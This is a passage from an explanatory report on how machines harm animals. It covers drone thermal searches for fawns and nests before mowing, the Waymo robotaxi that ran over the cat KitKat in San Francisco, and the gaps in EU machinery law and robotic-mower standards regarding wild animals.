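Reliable detection usually requires at least 3 by 3 pixels, which the fawn barely meets. A young hare 10 centimetres across would span fewer than 2 pixels. To make it span 3, the pilot would have to descend to about 23 metres, where each pass covers a strip little more than half as wide and the search takes nearly twice as long. A team that finds every fawn in a meadow may therefore miss young hares.

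Eggs are smaller still, but drones can find nests. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) describes a test in which Israel and Reinhard flew a thermal and an ordinary camera together over farmland. The thermal camera picked up lapwing nests whose eggs didn't show up in the ordinary footage.

The share of fawns that drones find varies widely between studies and with the time of day. In 2019, Cukor and colleagues reported that detection could reach 100 percent in good conditions, mainly between 4 and 6 in the morning, when the ground is coldest. Thurner and colleagues got far worse results that same year. They sent three teams to meadows across Bavaria on 20 days, and the cheaper of their two drones found 57 percent of the animals. The professional model, which came with software for detecting animals automatically, found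 30 percent. A hand-held infrared detector, carried through the grass on foot, found 67 percent.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Czech figure is a best case, while the Bavarian figures are averages that include the teams' early attempts. Thurner and colleagues stress that all these methods take practice. Drones and cameras have also improved since 2019. Still, a very high detection rate is somewhat doubtful unless someone checked the meadow afterwards, because the pilot's records don't include fawns the drone missed. Baur and colleagues, who relied mostly on drone searches, acknowledge that they assumed they had found every fawn but could not be sure.

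The drones did much better when Thurner and colleagues counted errors by field, with error rates of 14 percent for the cheaper model and 21 percent for the professional one, presumably because empty fields also count as successes. These rates may be more useful to a farmer deciding whether to start mowing, but the earlier figures of 57 and 30 percent are the ones that matter for a fawn in an occupied field.

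Finding the fawn doesn't guarantee that it survives, either. Kjellander, van der Heide and colleagues, who marked 40 fawns for *Thermal‐UAV assisted detection and relocation of roe deer fawns in managed grasslands*, write that it is uncertain how well fawns fare after people move them. However, according to Thurner and colleagues, experiments since 1965 have repeatedly contradicted the common belief that a doe rejects a fawn that people have touched.

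### Can software recognise a fawn?

A person usually decides whether a warm spot is a fawn. In the 2025 Czech study, the pilot zoomed in with an ordinary camera to rule out hares and other warm objects. Software could speed this up, but it has to recognise the animal from very little information.

Christiansen and colleagues found that animals become harder to recognise as the camera gets higher. They filmed rabbits and chickens from a lift, along with molehills, wooden poles and halogen lamps. Their program divided each warm spot into rings one pixel wide, working from the edge inward, and recorded the average temperature of each ring. The temperature just inside the edge tended to rise more steeply for animals than for other objects. When the program followed each spot over several frames, it correctly recognised 90.8 percent of the animal sightings with the camera 3 to 10 metres up, but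 only 63.4 percent at 10 to 20 metres.

A warm spot 3.5 pixels wide in a drone's image has only an outer ring and a pixel or two in the middle, so there are hardly any layers to peel away. Christiansen and colleagues suggested that a drone should first look for warm spots from high up and then descend to examine each one.

Newer software learns the difference from examples. DJI's Matrice 4 drones now let rescue groups train their own fawn detectors on thermal and ordinary images, according to DroneXL (2026). But training pictures are often lacking. Momoh and Ahmed (2026), in *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions*, had only about 60 real thermal images for their work on detecting animals from road vehicles, and made more by flipping, blurring and otherwise altering them. They also turned 514 ordinary animal photographs into artificial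 thermal images, much as Navimow generated pictures of hedgehogs.

Their best detector scored an excellent 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of both finding animals and avoiding false alarms. But it was trained on only 60 original images, which showed very few backgrounds and were meant to represent animals near roads. Detecting a fawn under tall grass, with only part of its back visible to the camera, is a different problem. Rescue teams film thousands of meadows every spring. If they pooled their recordings, including those of molehills, they could probably supply better training images than any laboratory.

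### Too many meadows for one morning

Even with a perfect detector, rescue teams would run short of time. In the 2019 Czech study, a drone covered about 14 hectares in a 25-minute flight. Flying without a break from 4 to 6 in the morning, it could cover about 67 hectares, but in practice teams have to change batteries, drive between fields and catch fawns. Thurner and colleagues' cheaper drone needed about 5 minutes per hectare on large fields, or 24 hectares in two hours, and up to 30 minutes per hectare on small ones. They calculated that a modern mower, which can cut more than 100 hectares in a day, would need five or six rescue teams of two or three people.

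Most of the people who search fields with drones before mowing are volunteers. Discover Wildlife describes a Bavarian group with 45 active members, including 12 drone pilots who set off before dawn. According to DroneXL, the German government is providing 2.1 million euros for thermal drones in 2026, with up to 3,000 euros for each, which is enough for at least 700. But the searches still have to fit into the early morning, and farmers in the same area tend to mow on the same dry days, so many fields need searching at once.

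Teams can save time by first searching the meadows most likely to hold fawns. Baur and colleagues compared 410 fields where searchers had found fawns with 469 where they had found none. Fawns were more common in varied landscapes with woodland nearby. Within a meadow, though, they tended to lie further from the trees, in places with good cover, so a team that searched only along the woodland edge could miss them.

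A cheaper idea is to drive the deer out before mowing instead of searching for them. Hunters in central Europe often use scent repellents for this. Cukor and colleagues (2025) tested a Czech product containing isovaleric acid, which smells of sweat and old cheese. They treated 20 meadows according to the maker's instructions, left 5 untreated as controls, and counted the deer from drones on 251 flights over two springs.

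The repellent had no significant effect. The median number of adult deer per 10 hectares was 5.72 before treatment and 8.25 afterwards, compared with 7.92 on the untreated meadows. The number of fawns didn't fall either. Female deer move into meadows in May to give birth, so the rise after treatment doesn't mean that the smell attracted them. With only five control plots, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but a farmer needs the meadow to be nearly free of deer, and the repellent didn't achieve that.

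Plastic sacks on poles may work better, at least for a night or two. Jarnemo put them up in fields where his marked fawns were lying, and by the next day the does had moved 18 of 22 fawns away. After two nights, 21 had gone. Does often move their fawns anyway, and 30 of 51 fawns without sacks nearby had also changed places after one night, so the sacks account for only part of the movement. Some does soon brought their young back. In later trials in Bavaria, sacks cleared fawns from the area permanently only about a third of the time.

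Kinser and colleagues warn that scaring meadow birds may also cause them to abandon their eggs, while chicks that have already hatched often scatter within the field, where the mower can still hit them. A nest has to stay where it is, so someone must find it and the mower must go around it. Kinser and colleagues recommend leaving about 40 by 40 metres uncut, because a smaller island of tall grass makes the nest easy prey for foxes. Foxes could therefore still take the eggs if a mower automatically lifts over a nest and drops again a few metres later.

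## Why did a driverless taxi run over a cat it had probably detected?

KitKat, a nine-year-old tabby who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco, should have been much easier for a sensor to detect than a fawn hidden under tall grass. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, he walked off the pavement on 16th Street and sat down by the front wheel of a driverless taxi that had stopped to pick up passengers. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo designs its cars to have no blind spots around them, but the taxi drove off and ran over KitKat with a rear tyre.

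### Two accounts and a video

Three days later, Waymo confirmed that its car had killed KitKat. In a statement published by Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, the company said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two people who had just left a nearby bar told the site they had seen KitKat sit in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walk underneath it. They said he was heading back towards the pavement when the car pulled away.

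A car that is already moving has almost no chance of avoiding a cat that runs under it, but if the cat is there before the car sets off, the car only has to stay where it is to avoid running the cat over.

Waymo gave a fuller account in a November report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), KitKat sat partly under the front right corner of the car while the passengers were boarding. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for him. KitKat moved further underneath, and the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement. The car then left, and its right rear tyre hit him at 5 mph (8 km/h).

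In December, the shop's owner released security footage that supports this version. Mission Local reported that KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), the pedestrian was Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat outside a bar 20 minutes earlier and was trying to lure him out.

Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local's managing editor, argued in KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* that both accounts could be true, because a cat can sit in front of a car and then dart under it. But according to Waymo's own report, KitKat moved under the car before the pedestrian stepped back, and the car left only after that. A Waymo spokeswoman told The New York Times that the first statement left Brigman out to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That reason doesn't explain why the statement also left out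 the time KitKat had spent by the wheel.

We therefore know where KitKat was when the car set off, but not whether the software had registered him. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected him while he was in front of it. She is probably right, because he approached from the pavement through an area the sensors are meant to cover. But he then sat very close to the car. According to *The Death of KitKat*, an article in the Changing Lanes newsletter, lidar typically can't resolve objects nearer than 30 to 50 centimetres, and cameras at windscreen height can't see things right next to the car. The sensors may therefore have had a clear view of him only briefly.

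### Keeping track of a hidden cat

Once KitKat was under the car, no sensor could detect him. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and industry experts told Mission Local that dirt would quickly disable such sensors. The car could avoid him only if its software kept a record that a cat had gone under and not come out.

Cummings says it couldn't do this. "There is no such thing as object permanence with these cars," she told the site. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which people acquire as very young children. She added that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory".

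Driving software can keep track of an object it can no longer see. It commonly predicts where each object will be in the next frame, then looks for a sensor reading that matches. If it finds none, it can keep the object on its list for a while before deleting it. This lets a car recognise a cyclist who passes behind a parked van as the same cyclist when she comes out the other side. Changing Lanes also describes driving systems as inferring what is beside and beneath the car from earlier observations, and suggests that this inference may have been wrong in KitKat's case.

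What matters is when the software deletes an object. Suppose it gives a probability *p* that a cat is in a certain place, and the sensors have a chance *d* of detecting a cat that is there. After a frame in which they detect nothing, the probability becomes

new *p* = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

If *p* starts at 99 percent and *d* is 90 percent, the probability falls to 91 percent after one empty frame, 50 percent after two and 9 percent after three. At ten frames a second, the car drops the cat from its list in about a third of a second. This is sensible on open road, because otherwise the car would keep braking for animals that had already left.

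Under the car, however, *d* is zero, so the formula leaves the probability at 99 percent no matter how many empty frames follow. Software that accounts for this blind area can keep a cat that walks under the bumper on its list until the sensors detect it coming out. If the software instead treats an empty frame the same way under the car as in the sensors' view, it will quickly drop the cat from its list.

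Waymo's account of the crash doesn't show which of these its software does. The company demonstrated a related ability at a 2025 conference, with a video in which lidar picked up people about to step into the road when the cameras had not, according to Fortune (2025). But detecting a partly hidden person is different from keeping track of someone who is completely hidden.

Cummings's explanation fits what happened, but so do two others. The software may never have classified KitKat as an animal, or it may have tracked him but given his safety too little weight to delay the trip. The car was standing still, so a lack of time to avoid him can't be the explanation.

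When an animal goes under a car, the car could stay still until the animal comes out. But a false alarm, such as mistaking a plastic bag for a cat, might leave the car waiting at the kerb until somebody checked. Changing Lanes argues that a 15-second sensor sweep before every departure, followed by a very slow start, would block cycle lanes and hold up buses. A check that applied only when something had gone under the car would delay far fewer trips. The newsletter also considers limiting cars to 5 km/h for the first three metres, but this would probably not have saved KitKat, because the car that hit him was moving at only 8 km/h.

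### The woman by the front wheel

The Waymo may well have had a better view of KitKat than a human driver would, so it is doubtful that, as Cummings believes, a human would probably have seen him go under the car and checked before leaving. An American driver sits on the left, and KitKat was on the ground at the front right corner, where the bonnet could easily have hidden him. Object permanence would not lead a driver to check for a cat they had never seen.

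A human driver would have been much more likely to notice Brigman. She believes anyone who saw her kneeling and looking under the car would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in new car technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how pedestrians will move and can interpret a police officer's hand signals. He thought the car probably couldn't work out that her crouching might mean something was wrong. It waited until she was out of its path, which kept her safe, and then drove off.

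Brigman also had no quick way to stop the taxi. The only official option for a person outside a Waymo is to scan a QR code on the car, which leads to a web page with contact details. Passengers can press a button for help, but the ones in this taxi had only just got in. The cars have external microphones, which Waymo (2026) says detect important sounds such as approaching emergency vehicles. In principle, the cars could also use them to detect someone shouting "stop", although pranksters would soon use this to strand taxis. It might not have helped here, because Brigman says she froze.

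### A woman under a Cruise car

A similar accident had happened to a woman in San Francisco two years earlier. In October 2023, another vehicle hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 mph while she was pinned underneath. She reportedly suffered broken arms and legs and a head injury. California revoked Cruise's licence, and the company later shut down.

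Scott Moura, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Mission Local that the lack of sensors underneath the cars appears to have been a factor in both cases. But the Cruise software had more information. According to Changing Lanes, investigators noted that parts of the woman's legs were still visible to the sensors. The car had also just been in a collision, which is a good reason to stay still. Avoiding KitKat depended much more on the software's memory of what the sensors had detected earlier.

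Still, the Cruise crash had shown every robotaxi company that it is dangerous to drive off without accounting for what may be under the car. Cummings called KitKat's death "100 percent foreseeable". Even companies that care only about people have a reason to act, because a toddler could also crawl under a parked taxi, and software that loses track of anything it can't see will lose track of the child too.

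### Dogs in front of moving cars

Waymo's cars have also hit animals that ran out in front of them, leaving little time to react. On 21 May 2023, a Waymo detected a small dog but still killed it. The dog had come out from behind a parked vehicle, according to *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023). The car was travelling at about 23 mph (37 km/h) and would have needed about 13 metres to stop, even with firm braking, so Waymo's claim that it couldn't avoid the dog is plausible if the dog appeared closer than that.

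Waymo also replayed the crash in a simulation, using a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired, and concluded that this driver couldn't have avoided the dog either. That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't explain why the car didn't brake. The simulation would also be a poor way to judge KitKat's death, because the car at the kerb didn't lack quick reactions.

Later reports suggest that Waymo's software does take dogs into account to some extent. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a car that braked heavily for a small dog that ran out between two parked cars. A front tyre touched the dog just as the car was stopping. In June 2026, a car in San Francisco slowed and steered left to avoid another dog but still hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut.

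It is less clear what happened when a Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco on 30 November 2025, about five weeks after KitKat's death. Waymo reported that the car was travelling at 20 mph and struck a "domestic animal" in its lane, according to the copy of its report published by Platform Aeronaut. The report doesn't mention detection, braking or steering. Waymo mentions braking in other reports, so this car may not have braked, but the reports vary too much in detail to be sure. The dog had severe pelvic injuries and its owners decided to have it put down, according to KQED. Waymo reportedly offered to help with the medical costs and pay for the adoption of a new pet.

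These cases count against the argument in the newsletter Changing Lanes that robotaxis in San Francisco hit animals at low speed near the kerb, while picking up or dropping off passengers. The argument drew on three earlier collisions, including KitKat's and the one in May 2023. But the car in May 2023 was moving at 23 mph, and the dog hit in November 2025 was in a traffic lane. KitKat's death seems to be the unusual one. A faster reaction might save a dog that runs into the road, but it wouldn't help a cat that the software has already lost track of.

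### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's defenders point out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year. *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that when journalists asked about KitKat, the city's animal control agency had the bodies of 12 other cats in its cooler, all thought to have been hit by cars in recent weeks. Those deaths drew no headlines, partly because no robot was involved and partly because KitKat was a neighbourhood celebrity. But human drivers also cover far more miles in the city than Waymo's cars, so the totals can't show which are more dangerous to cats.

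By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured people, and 82 percent fewer that injured people at all, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have also found lower crash rates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall and 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

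None of this shows whether Waymo's cars are safer for cats, because the 95 and 82 percent figures count only injuries to people. In the NHTSA data, KitKat's death has the outcome "No Injured Reported".

Another common measure of a crash is how much it changes a vehicle's speed. Waymo (2025) judged that three crashes with small animals had changed the speed by less than 1 mph, its mildest class. One of them involved an apparent cat in the Phoenix area and a car travelling at 35 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. The classification is correct. If a car weighing 2,200 kilograms hits a 5-kilogram cat at that speed and carries it along, the car slows by about

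35 × 5 ÷ 2,205 = 0.08 mph.

The passengers would barely feel the collision, but the cat would go from a standstill to almost 35 mph. A measure that helps predict injuries to people in cars therefore puts a crash that could easily kill a cat in the same class as one that scratches a bumper.

Some of Waymo's advantage over human drivers probably carries over to animals. Its cars have no driver who might be drunk or texting, and Teoh and colleagues found that they ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers, which suggests that they respond well to what is in front of them. But a cat is much harder to detect than a car, and the crash statistics don't measure how well the software keeps track of an animal under the car. Waymo's cars could be better than people at avoiding dogs in the road but worse at pulling away from the kerb safely when somebody is trying to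 rescue a cat.

A proper comparison would need the number of animals killed per mile by each kind of driver. *Waymo hits a dog*, by the animal welfare group No Kill Advocacy Center, counts at least 14 collisions between Waymo's cars and animals since mid-2021, with five deaths. Because five is a small number, the long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 deaths, even if the count is complete. The city doesn't keep a count for human drivers.

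Even if Waymo's cars kill fewer cats per mile, that wouldn't justify leaving a fixable fault in place. Teoh and colleagues argue similarly about harm to people, saying that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo can also update the software in its whole fleet, which included about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area by late 2025, while a city has no equivalent way to change all its human drivers.

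### Proposals since KitKat's death

Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution asking California to let voters decide whether driverless cars may operate where they live. None of the experts Mission Local contacted supported the idea. Cummings called it a "bureaucratic nightmare", though she would let counties ask to keep driverless cars out of particular areas, such as those with many homeless encampments.

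Neither proposal deals with the space under the car. Changing Lanes reported in November 2025 that neither Waymo nor its competitor Zoox was known to have announced sensors for that space since the Cruise crash. The new radar that Waymo described in February 2026 performs better in rain and snow, but bad weather had nothing to do with KitKat's death.

The No Kill Advocacy Center wants a law that would require driverless cars to brake for cats and other small animals. Such a law could help dogs that run into the road, but the car that ran over KitKat had already stopped and needed to stay stopped. Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, has suggestions that fit his case better. She thinks the company should put sensors under its cars and give people outside a way to communicate with them.

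## Which animals do safety rules require designers to consider?

European machine safety law gives some protection to a pet cat like KitKat, but hardly any to a hedgehog. The main text, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which engineers call the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that makers must meet before they can sell a machine in the EU. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

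According to the first article of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, its requirements are meant to protect the health and safety of persons, "where appropriate" domestic animals and property, and "where applicable" the environment. In the preamble, the European Union explains that domestic animals include farm animals. Neither passage mentions wild animals. The detailed requirements mention insects only as something that makers must keep out of food machinery.

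Wild animals don't qualify for protection as property either, because they generally belong to nobody. As written, the rules therefore give a mower's maker more reason to protect a garden hose, which somebody owns, than a hedgehog.

The regulation doesn't define "domestic animal", which leaves some odd cases. A mower would injure a fallow deer fawn on a venison farm and one in the next meadow in the same way, but the first is presumably a farm animal and the second is wild.

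### Cars and tractors have their own rules

The Machinery Regulation would not cover the taxi that killed KitKat even if it operated in Europe, because the regulation excludes motor vehicles that come under a separate EU approval law. It excludes farm and forestry tractors for the same reason. The European Union wanted the regulation to cover the risks of what a machine does and to leave the risks of transport to other laws.

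The Machinery Regulation still applies to machinery mounted on these vehicles. When a tractor pushes a mower through a meadow, the regulation covers the mower's blades but not the tractor's wheels, although either can kill a fawn.

The regulation covers small road vehicles that need no such approval, including some e-scooters, except for the risks of driving on public roads. A delivery robot probably belongs in this group. Its maker would then have to consider a dog in a private courtyard, but perhaps not one at a road crossing.

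### A rabbit and a hedgehog on the same lawn

Every manufacturer must assess a machine's risks in five steps. Suppose a firm plans to sell a robotic mower for family gardens. A pet rabbit grazes loose on the lawn in a few of these gardens, and a hedgehog comes through the hedge at night in many more.

The firm first determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means a use that the instructions don't intend but that predictable human behaviour may lead to. Some owners will forget that the rabbit is outside, and some will run the mower after dark, either despite the manual's advice or without having read it. The firm has to allow for both kinds of owner, so the assessment includes both animals at this stage.

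The next step is to identify the hazards and the situations in which they could do harm. The legal definition of a hazard isn't limited to people, so a rabbit or a hedgehog under the deck belongs on the list.

The firm then estimates each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability. A simple estimate would be

injuries per year = gardens × encounters per garden × chance of injury per encounter

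Suppose the firm sells 10,000 mowers. Rabbits run loose in 100 of the gardens and meet the mower ten times a year in each, but they usually run away, so only one encounter in 1,000 causes an injury. The mowers therefore injure 100 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 rabbit a year. Hedgehogs visit 3,000 of the gardens and meet the mower just as often in each, but they stay where they are, so one encounter in 100 causes an injury. That makes 3,000 × 10 ÷ 100, or 300 injured hedgehogs a year. These numbers are invented, but a firm that made an honest estimate could well find that hedgehogs are the mower's main victims.

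The firm can stop considering the hedgehog at the fourth step, when it decides which risks it needs to reduce. It must decide "in accordance with the objective of this Regulation", and that objective covers persons and, where appropriate, domestic animals. The firm may therefore have to reduce the risk to the one rabbit but not to the 300 hedgehogs.

In the last step, the firm removes the hazards or reduces the risks it has decided to deal with, in a fixed order that starts with the design. It might lower the edge of the deck to keep the rabbit out. This would probably help hedgehogs too, but the firm doesn't have to check.

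Even the rabbit may not be protected, because the regulation doesn't define when it is "appropriate" to protect domestic animals. The sensible reading is that it depends on whether the machine is likely to come near them, which is true of a milking robot but not of a metal press. A garden mower should also qualify, but its manufacturer could argue that a sentence in the manual about keeping pets indoors is enough.

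### Why a hedgehog doesn't count as part of the environment

The regulation also aims to protect the environment, which in everyday language includes hedgehogs. However, the general principles for the safety requirements limit the environmental ones to machinery for applying pesticides, which section 2.4 calls "plant protection products". The maker of a spraying robot must assess the risk that pesticide ends up in the wrong place and design the robot to prevent drift. The maker therefore has to consider whether the spray will reach a hedge where partridges nest, but not whether the robot's wheels will crush the eggs.

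The regulation narrows the scope further by defining a danger zone as an area in or around a machine where a person is at risk. The space under a mower's deck is a danger zone even when nobody is there, because the blades could cut a hand or foot. A hedgehog under the deck is therefore at least in a place that the maker has to consider. But if a light weeding robot can roll over a farmer's boot without hurting him, the ground in front of its wheels is not a danger zone, even if the wheels would crush a lark's nest.

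A similar limit applies when the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which kinds of machines need stricter checks before sale. It must consider how badly a person could be hurt, how many people could be affected, and evidence from past accidents. Under these criteria, even very good evidence of injured hedgehogs would have little effect on the decision.

The stricter checks already apply to some safety components that use machine learning, but a component sold separately is defined as a safety component only if its failure endangers people. An add-on camera that only recognises hedgehogs wouldn't qualify, so its maker could sell it without the stricter check on whether it works. The status of a camera built into the mower is less clear, because the definition of a safety function refers to risk without mentioning people.

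### Detecting "any other obstacle"

Autonomous mobile machinery has to meet an extra requirement that mentions animals. It must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby. If the risk assessment shows that both are necessary, the maker has to provide both.

The duty to detect obstacles applies only to those that could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine. A hedgehog on a lawn usually doesn't meet this test, because a mower that runs over it usually keeps working and puts nobody else in danger. A wild boar could damage a field robot or tip it over, so the robot's maker would have to consider boar. As with Volvo's system for detecting moose, the rule covers wild animals when they are big enough to create one of these dangers.

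A maker who relies on an enclosed zone may not need to detect animals. A fence keeps out people and most dogs, but it doesn't protect a hedgehog that squeezes underneath or a hare born inside.

One sentence in the same section goes further, requiring that when mobile machinery pulls a trailer or other equipment, its movements must not create risks "for persons, domestic animals or to any other obstacle in the danger zone". Taken literally, this protects the obstacle itself, so a fawn in front of a mower towed by a field robot would have legal protection, provided that the robot doesn't count as a tractor.

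This wording is the most favourable to wild animals in the regulation, but a court would probably not read it as protecting them. That reading would also protect molehills, which no towed mower could avoid damaging. The wording more likely means that the machine must not crash into things.

The Commission could clarify this in its official guide to the regulation, though the guide won't be legally binding. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety software, reports that four chapters of the official guide had appeared by November 2026. They cover topics such as vibrations and seat belts. The editors were still working on the notes about autonomous mobile machines.

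### Killing an animal without leaving the lawn

The regulation also has a rule for machines whose behaviour can change as they learn. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This deals with the common worry that autonomous machines will go somewhere or do something nobody planned.

Incidental harm can occur even when a machine is doing its defined task in its defined space, as when a mower cuts a hedgehog that has wandered into the middle of the lawn. Better control over where the mower goes would prevent this injury only if the maker or owner had drawn the boundary with hedgehogs in mind, for example by leaving out a strip along the hedge.

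A sentence in the rules on movement is more useful. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to take account of the risks of the area where it will work. A maker who knows that its mowers will work where hedgehogs live could treat this as a reason to plan for them. But "risks" here presumably means risks to those whom the regulation protects, so this argument has the same difficulty as the one at the fourth step of the assessment.

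### What the robotic-mower standard tests

The regulation is too general to specify how hard a mower may bump into something. Product standards provide that detail. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The laboratory tests in a mower standard may therefore affect animals more than the wording of the law does.

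CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, issues EN 50636-2-107, the standard for robotic mowers. According to the scope published by SIST, the Slovenian standards body, the standard deals with "all the significant hazards" of these mowers but excludes environmental hazards other than noise. An injury to a hedgehog must then be either an environmental hazard, which the standard leaves out, or not a significant hazard.

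The table of contents lists tests with a model foot and a model finger, tests for objects that the blades throw out, and a test of the obstruction sensor, but no test with a model animal. A maker can therefore pass every listed test without finding out what the mower does to an animal, even the rabbit, which the law protects where appropriate.

The foot test shows why a test designed for people may not protect small animals. According to SIST, the tester pushes a model foot towards the blades from all around the mower, at any height and tilted by up to 15 degrees, with a force of up to 20 newtons. The tester stops if the housing lifts or moves, or if the foot reaches the path of the blades. This thoroughly tests whether a foot can get in from the side. However, the leg above a foot stops the mower from driving over it, whereas a young hedgehog has nothing above it, so the whole animal can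 pass under the deck.

Other requirements limit the energy of a collision and where the mower can go. The mower may hit an obstacle with at most 5 joules of energy, the energy of a 10 kg mower moving at 1 metre a second. It must not cross the boundary of its working area by more than its own length. If it loses the signal that marks the boundary, its blades must stop within 5 seconds. A mower can meet all these requirements and still injure an animal inside the boundary.

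BSI's *EN 50636-2-107:2015+A1:2018* (2018), the British edition, notes that the UK committee voted against the standard and was concerned that the lift sensor's operating angle of 60 degrees was too large. If this means that a mower can tip 60 degrees before its blades have to stop, a hedgehog will not lift it far enough to stop them, though manufacturers can fit more sensitive sensors.

The committee has changed the standard when it wanted to protect somebody new. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018) added an extra foot test for children. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) dealt with the foot of a kneeling child, which presumably meets the mower at a different angle from a standing child's. The hedgehog dummy that Rasmussen and her colleagues proposed would be the same kind of addition. It would need a new shape, a pass mark and, probably hardest to get, a decision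 that hedgehogs matter enough to test for.

### Animals as objects

Robots that help people at home have a separate safety standard, EN ISO 13482. According to Tran and colleagues, it sets requirements for safe operation near people but treats bystanders, including pedestrians and animals, as generic "safety-related objects". They object that this puts an animal on the same level as a static obstacle.

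A robot that stops for every object in its path doesn't need to tell a sleeping cat from a chair, and it may be safer than one that has to recognise the cat first. The distinction matters more when the animal moves or when the robot pushes light objects aside. An animal can jump away from one wheel and land in front of another. Nudging a cushion is harmless, but a robot that can't tell a cushion from a kitten needs to be gentle with both.

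Tran and colleagues report that Germany's ethics code for automated driving requires developers to program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The code also acknowledges that the German constitution protects "higher animals".

Few people would want a car to swerve into oncoming traffic to save a hedgehog, so putting people before animals is not very controversial. But the code's rule applies only when protecting an animal would endanger a person, and often it wouldn't. The taxi that ran over KitKat could have waited at the kerb without putting anybody at risk, so the rule would have given it no reason to leave. The rule also groups animals with property, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether a car should scrape a parked van to avoid a dog.

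The rule can't be meant to excuse a car from braking hard for an animal whenever braking poses even a tiny risk of injury to a person. Any sudden braking carries some risk for the passengers and for the car behind, so a developer could use that reading to argue that the car never has to brake hard for an animal. There would then be little point in acknowledging that animals have constitutional protection.

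### The case for leaving wild animals out

There are good reasons to keep the scope of a machine safety law narrow. The European Union wanted the Machinery Regulation to define its concepts as precisely as possible so that manufacturers would know what they have to do. "Wild animals" is a very imprecise category, because it includes frogs, beetles and earthworms as well as deer and hedgehogs. Every mower kills insects, so a duty to avoid harming wild animals would either ban mowing or have little effect.

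Domestic animals also make liability clearer. When a mower injures a pet rabbit, the owner notices, has a vet's bill and can complain to the maker. A hedgehog has no owner, and often nobody knows when it was hurt or by which machine. If makers had a general duty towards wildlife, they could face claims over any dead animal found near a lawn, with little chance of proving that their mower wasn't involved.

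Defenders of a narrow scope can also point out that wildlife law already applies to the people who use the machines and penalises some of the harm they do. It can cover many more species because it deals with what somebody did in a particular place. An owner may know that there is a nest in the hedge, but a maker who sells the same mower in Finland and Greece can't, and the animals at risk differ between the two countries.

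These arguments work well against a duty towards all wild animals, but much less well against a test for one or two species that mowers are known to injure. A dummy of a fixed size and weight is as precise as a model of a child's foot. A maker whose mower passed could also use the result as evidence in a dispute. And when makers can't fully meet a requirement with current technology, the regulation already requires them only to come as close as possible.

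Wildlife law is also a poor substitute for a design rule when the user can't see the animal. It can discourage people from mowing at night, but it can't change the mower's design, for example by lowering the edge of the deck.

A country that wanted to act alone would also face a legal difficulty, because the regulation doesn't let member states block, for reasons it covers, the sale of a machine that complies with it. The regulation barely covers wild animals, so a government could argue that a national hedgehog test falls outside it. A maker could reply that the regulation does cover the environment and deliberately limits its environmental rules to pesticides. It isn't clear who would be right, which may be one reason why towns have restricted when people use mowers instead of which mowers shops can sell.

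Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which are mainly about risks to people, so they probably won't cover wild animals.

Changing a product standard is likely to be quicker than changing the law. One expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues made this point about autonomous vehicles and robots in general, arguing that flexible standards can develop faster. For mowers, CENELEC could start with a test for guinea pigs, which many families let graze on the lawn in summer. Guinea pigs are domestic animals, so the test would fit the stated purpose of the regulation. A guinea pig also weighs about as much as an adult hedgehog and often freezes when frightened. A mower that was safe for guinea pigs would probably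 be much safer for adult hedgehogs, though testing for young hedgehogs would require a smaller dummy.

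## Who should prevent the harm: the maker, the operator or the machine?

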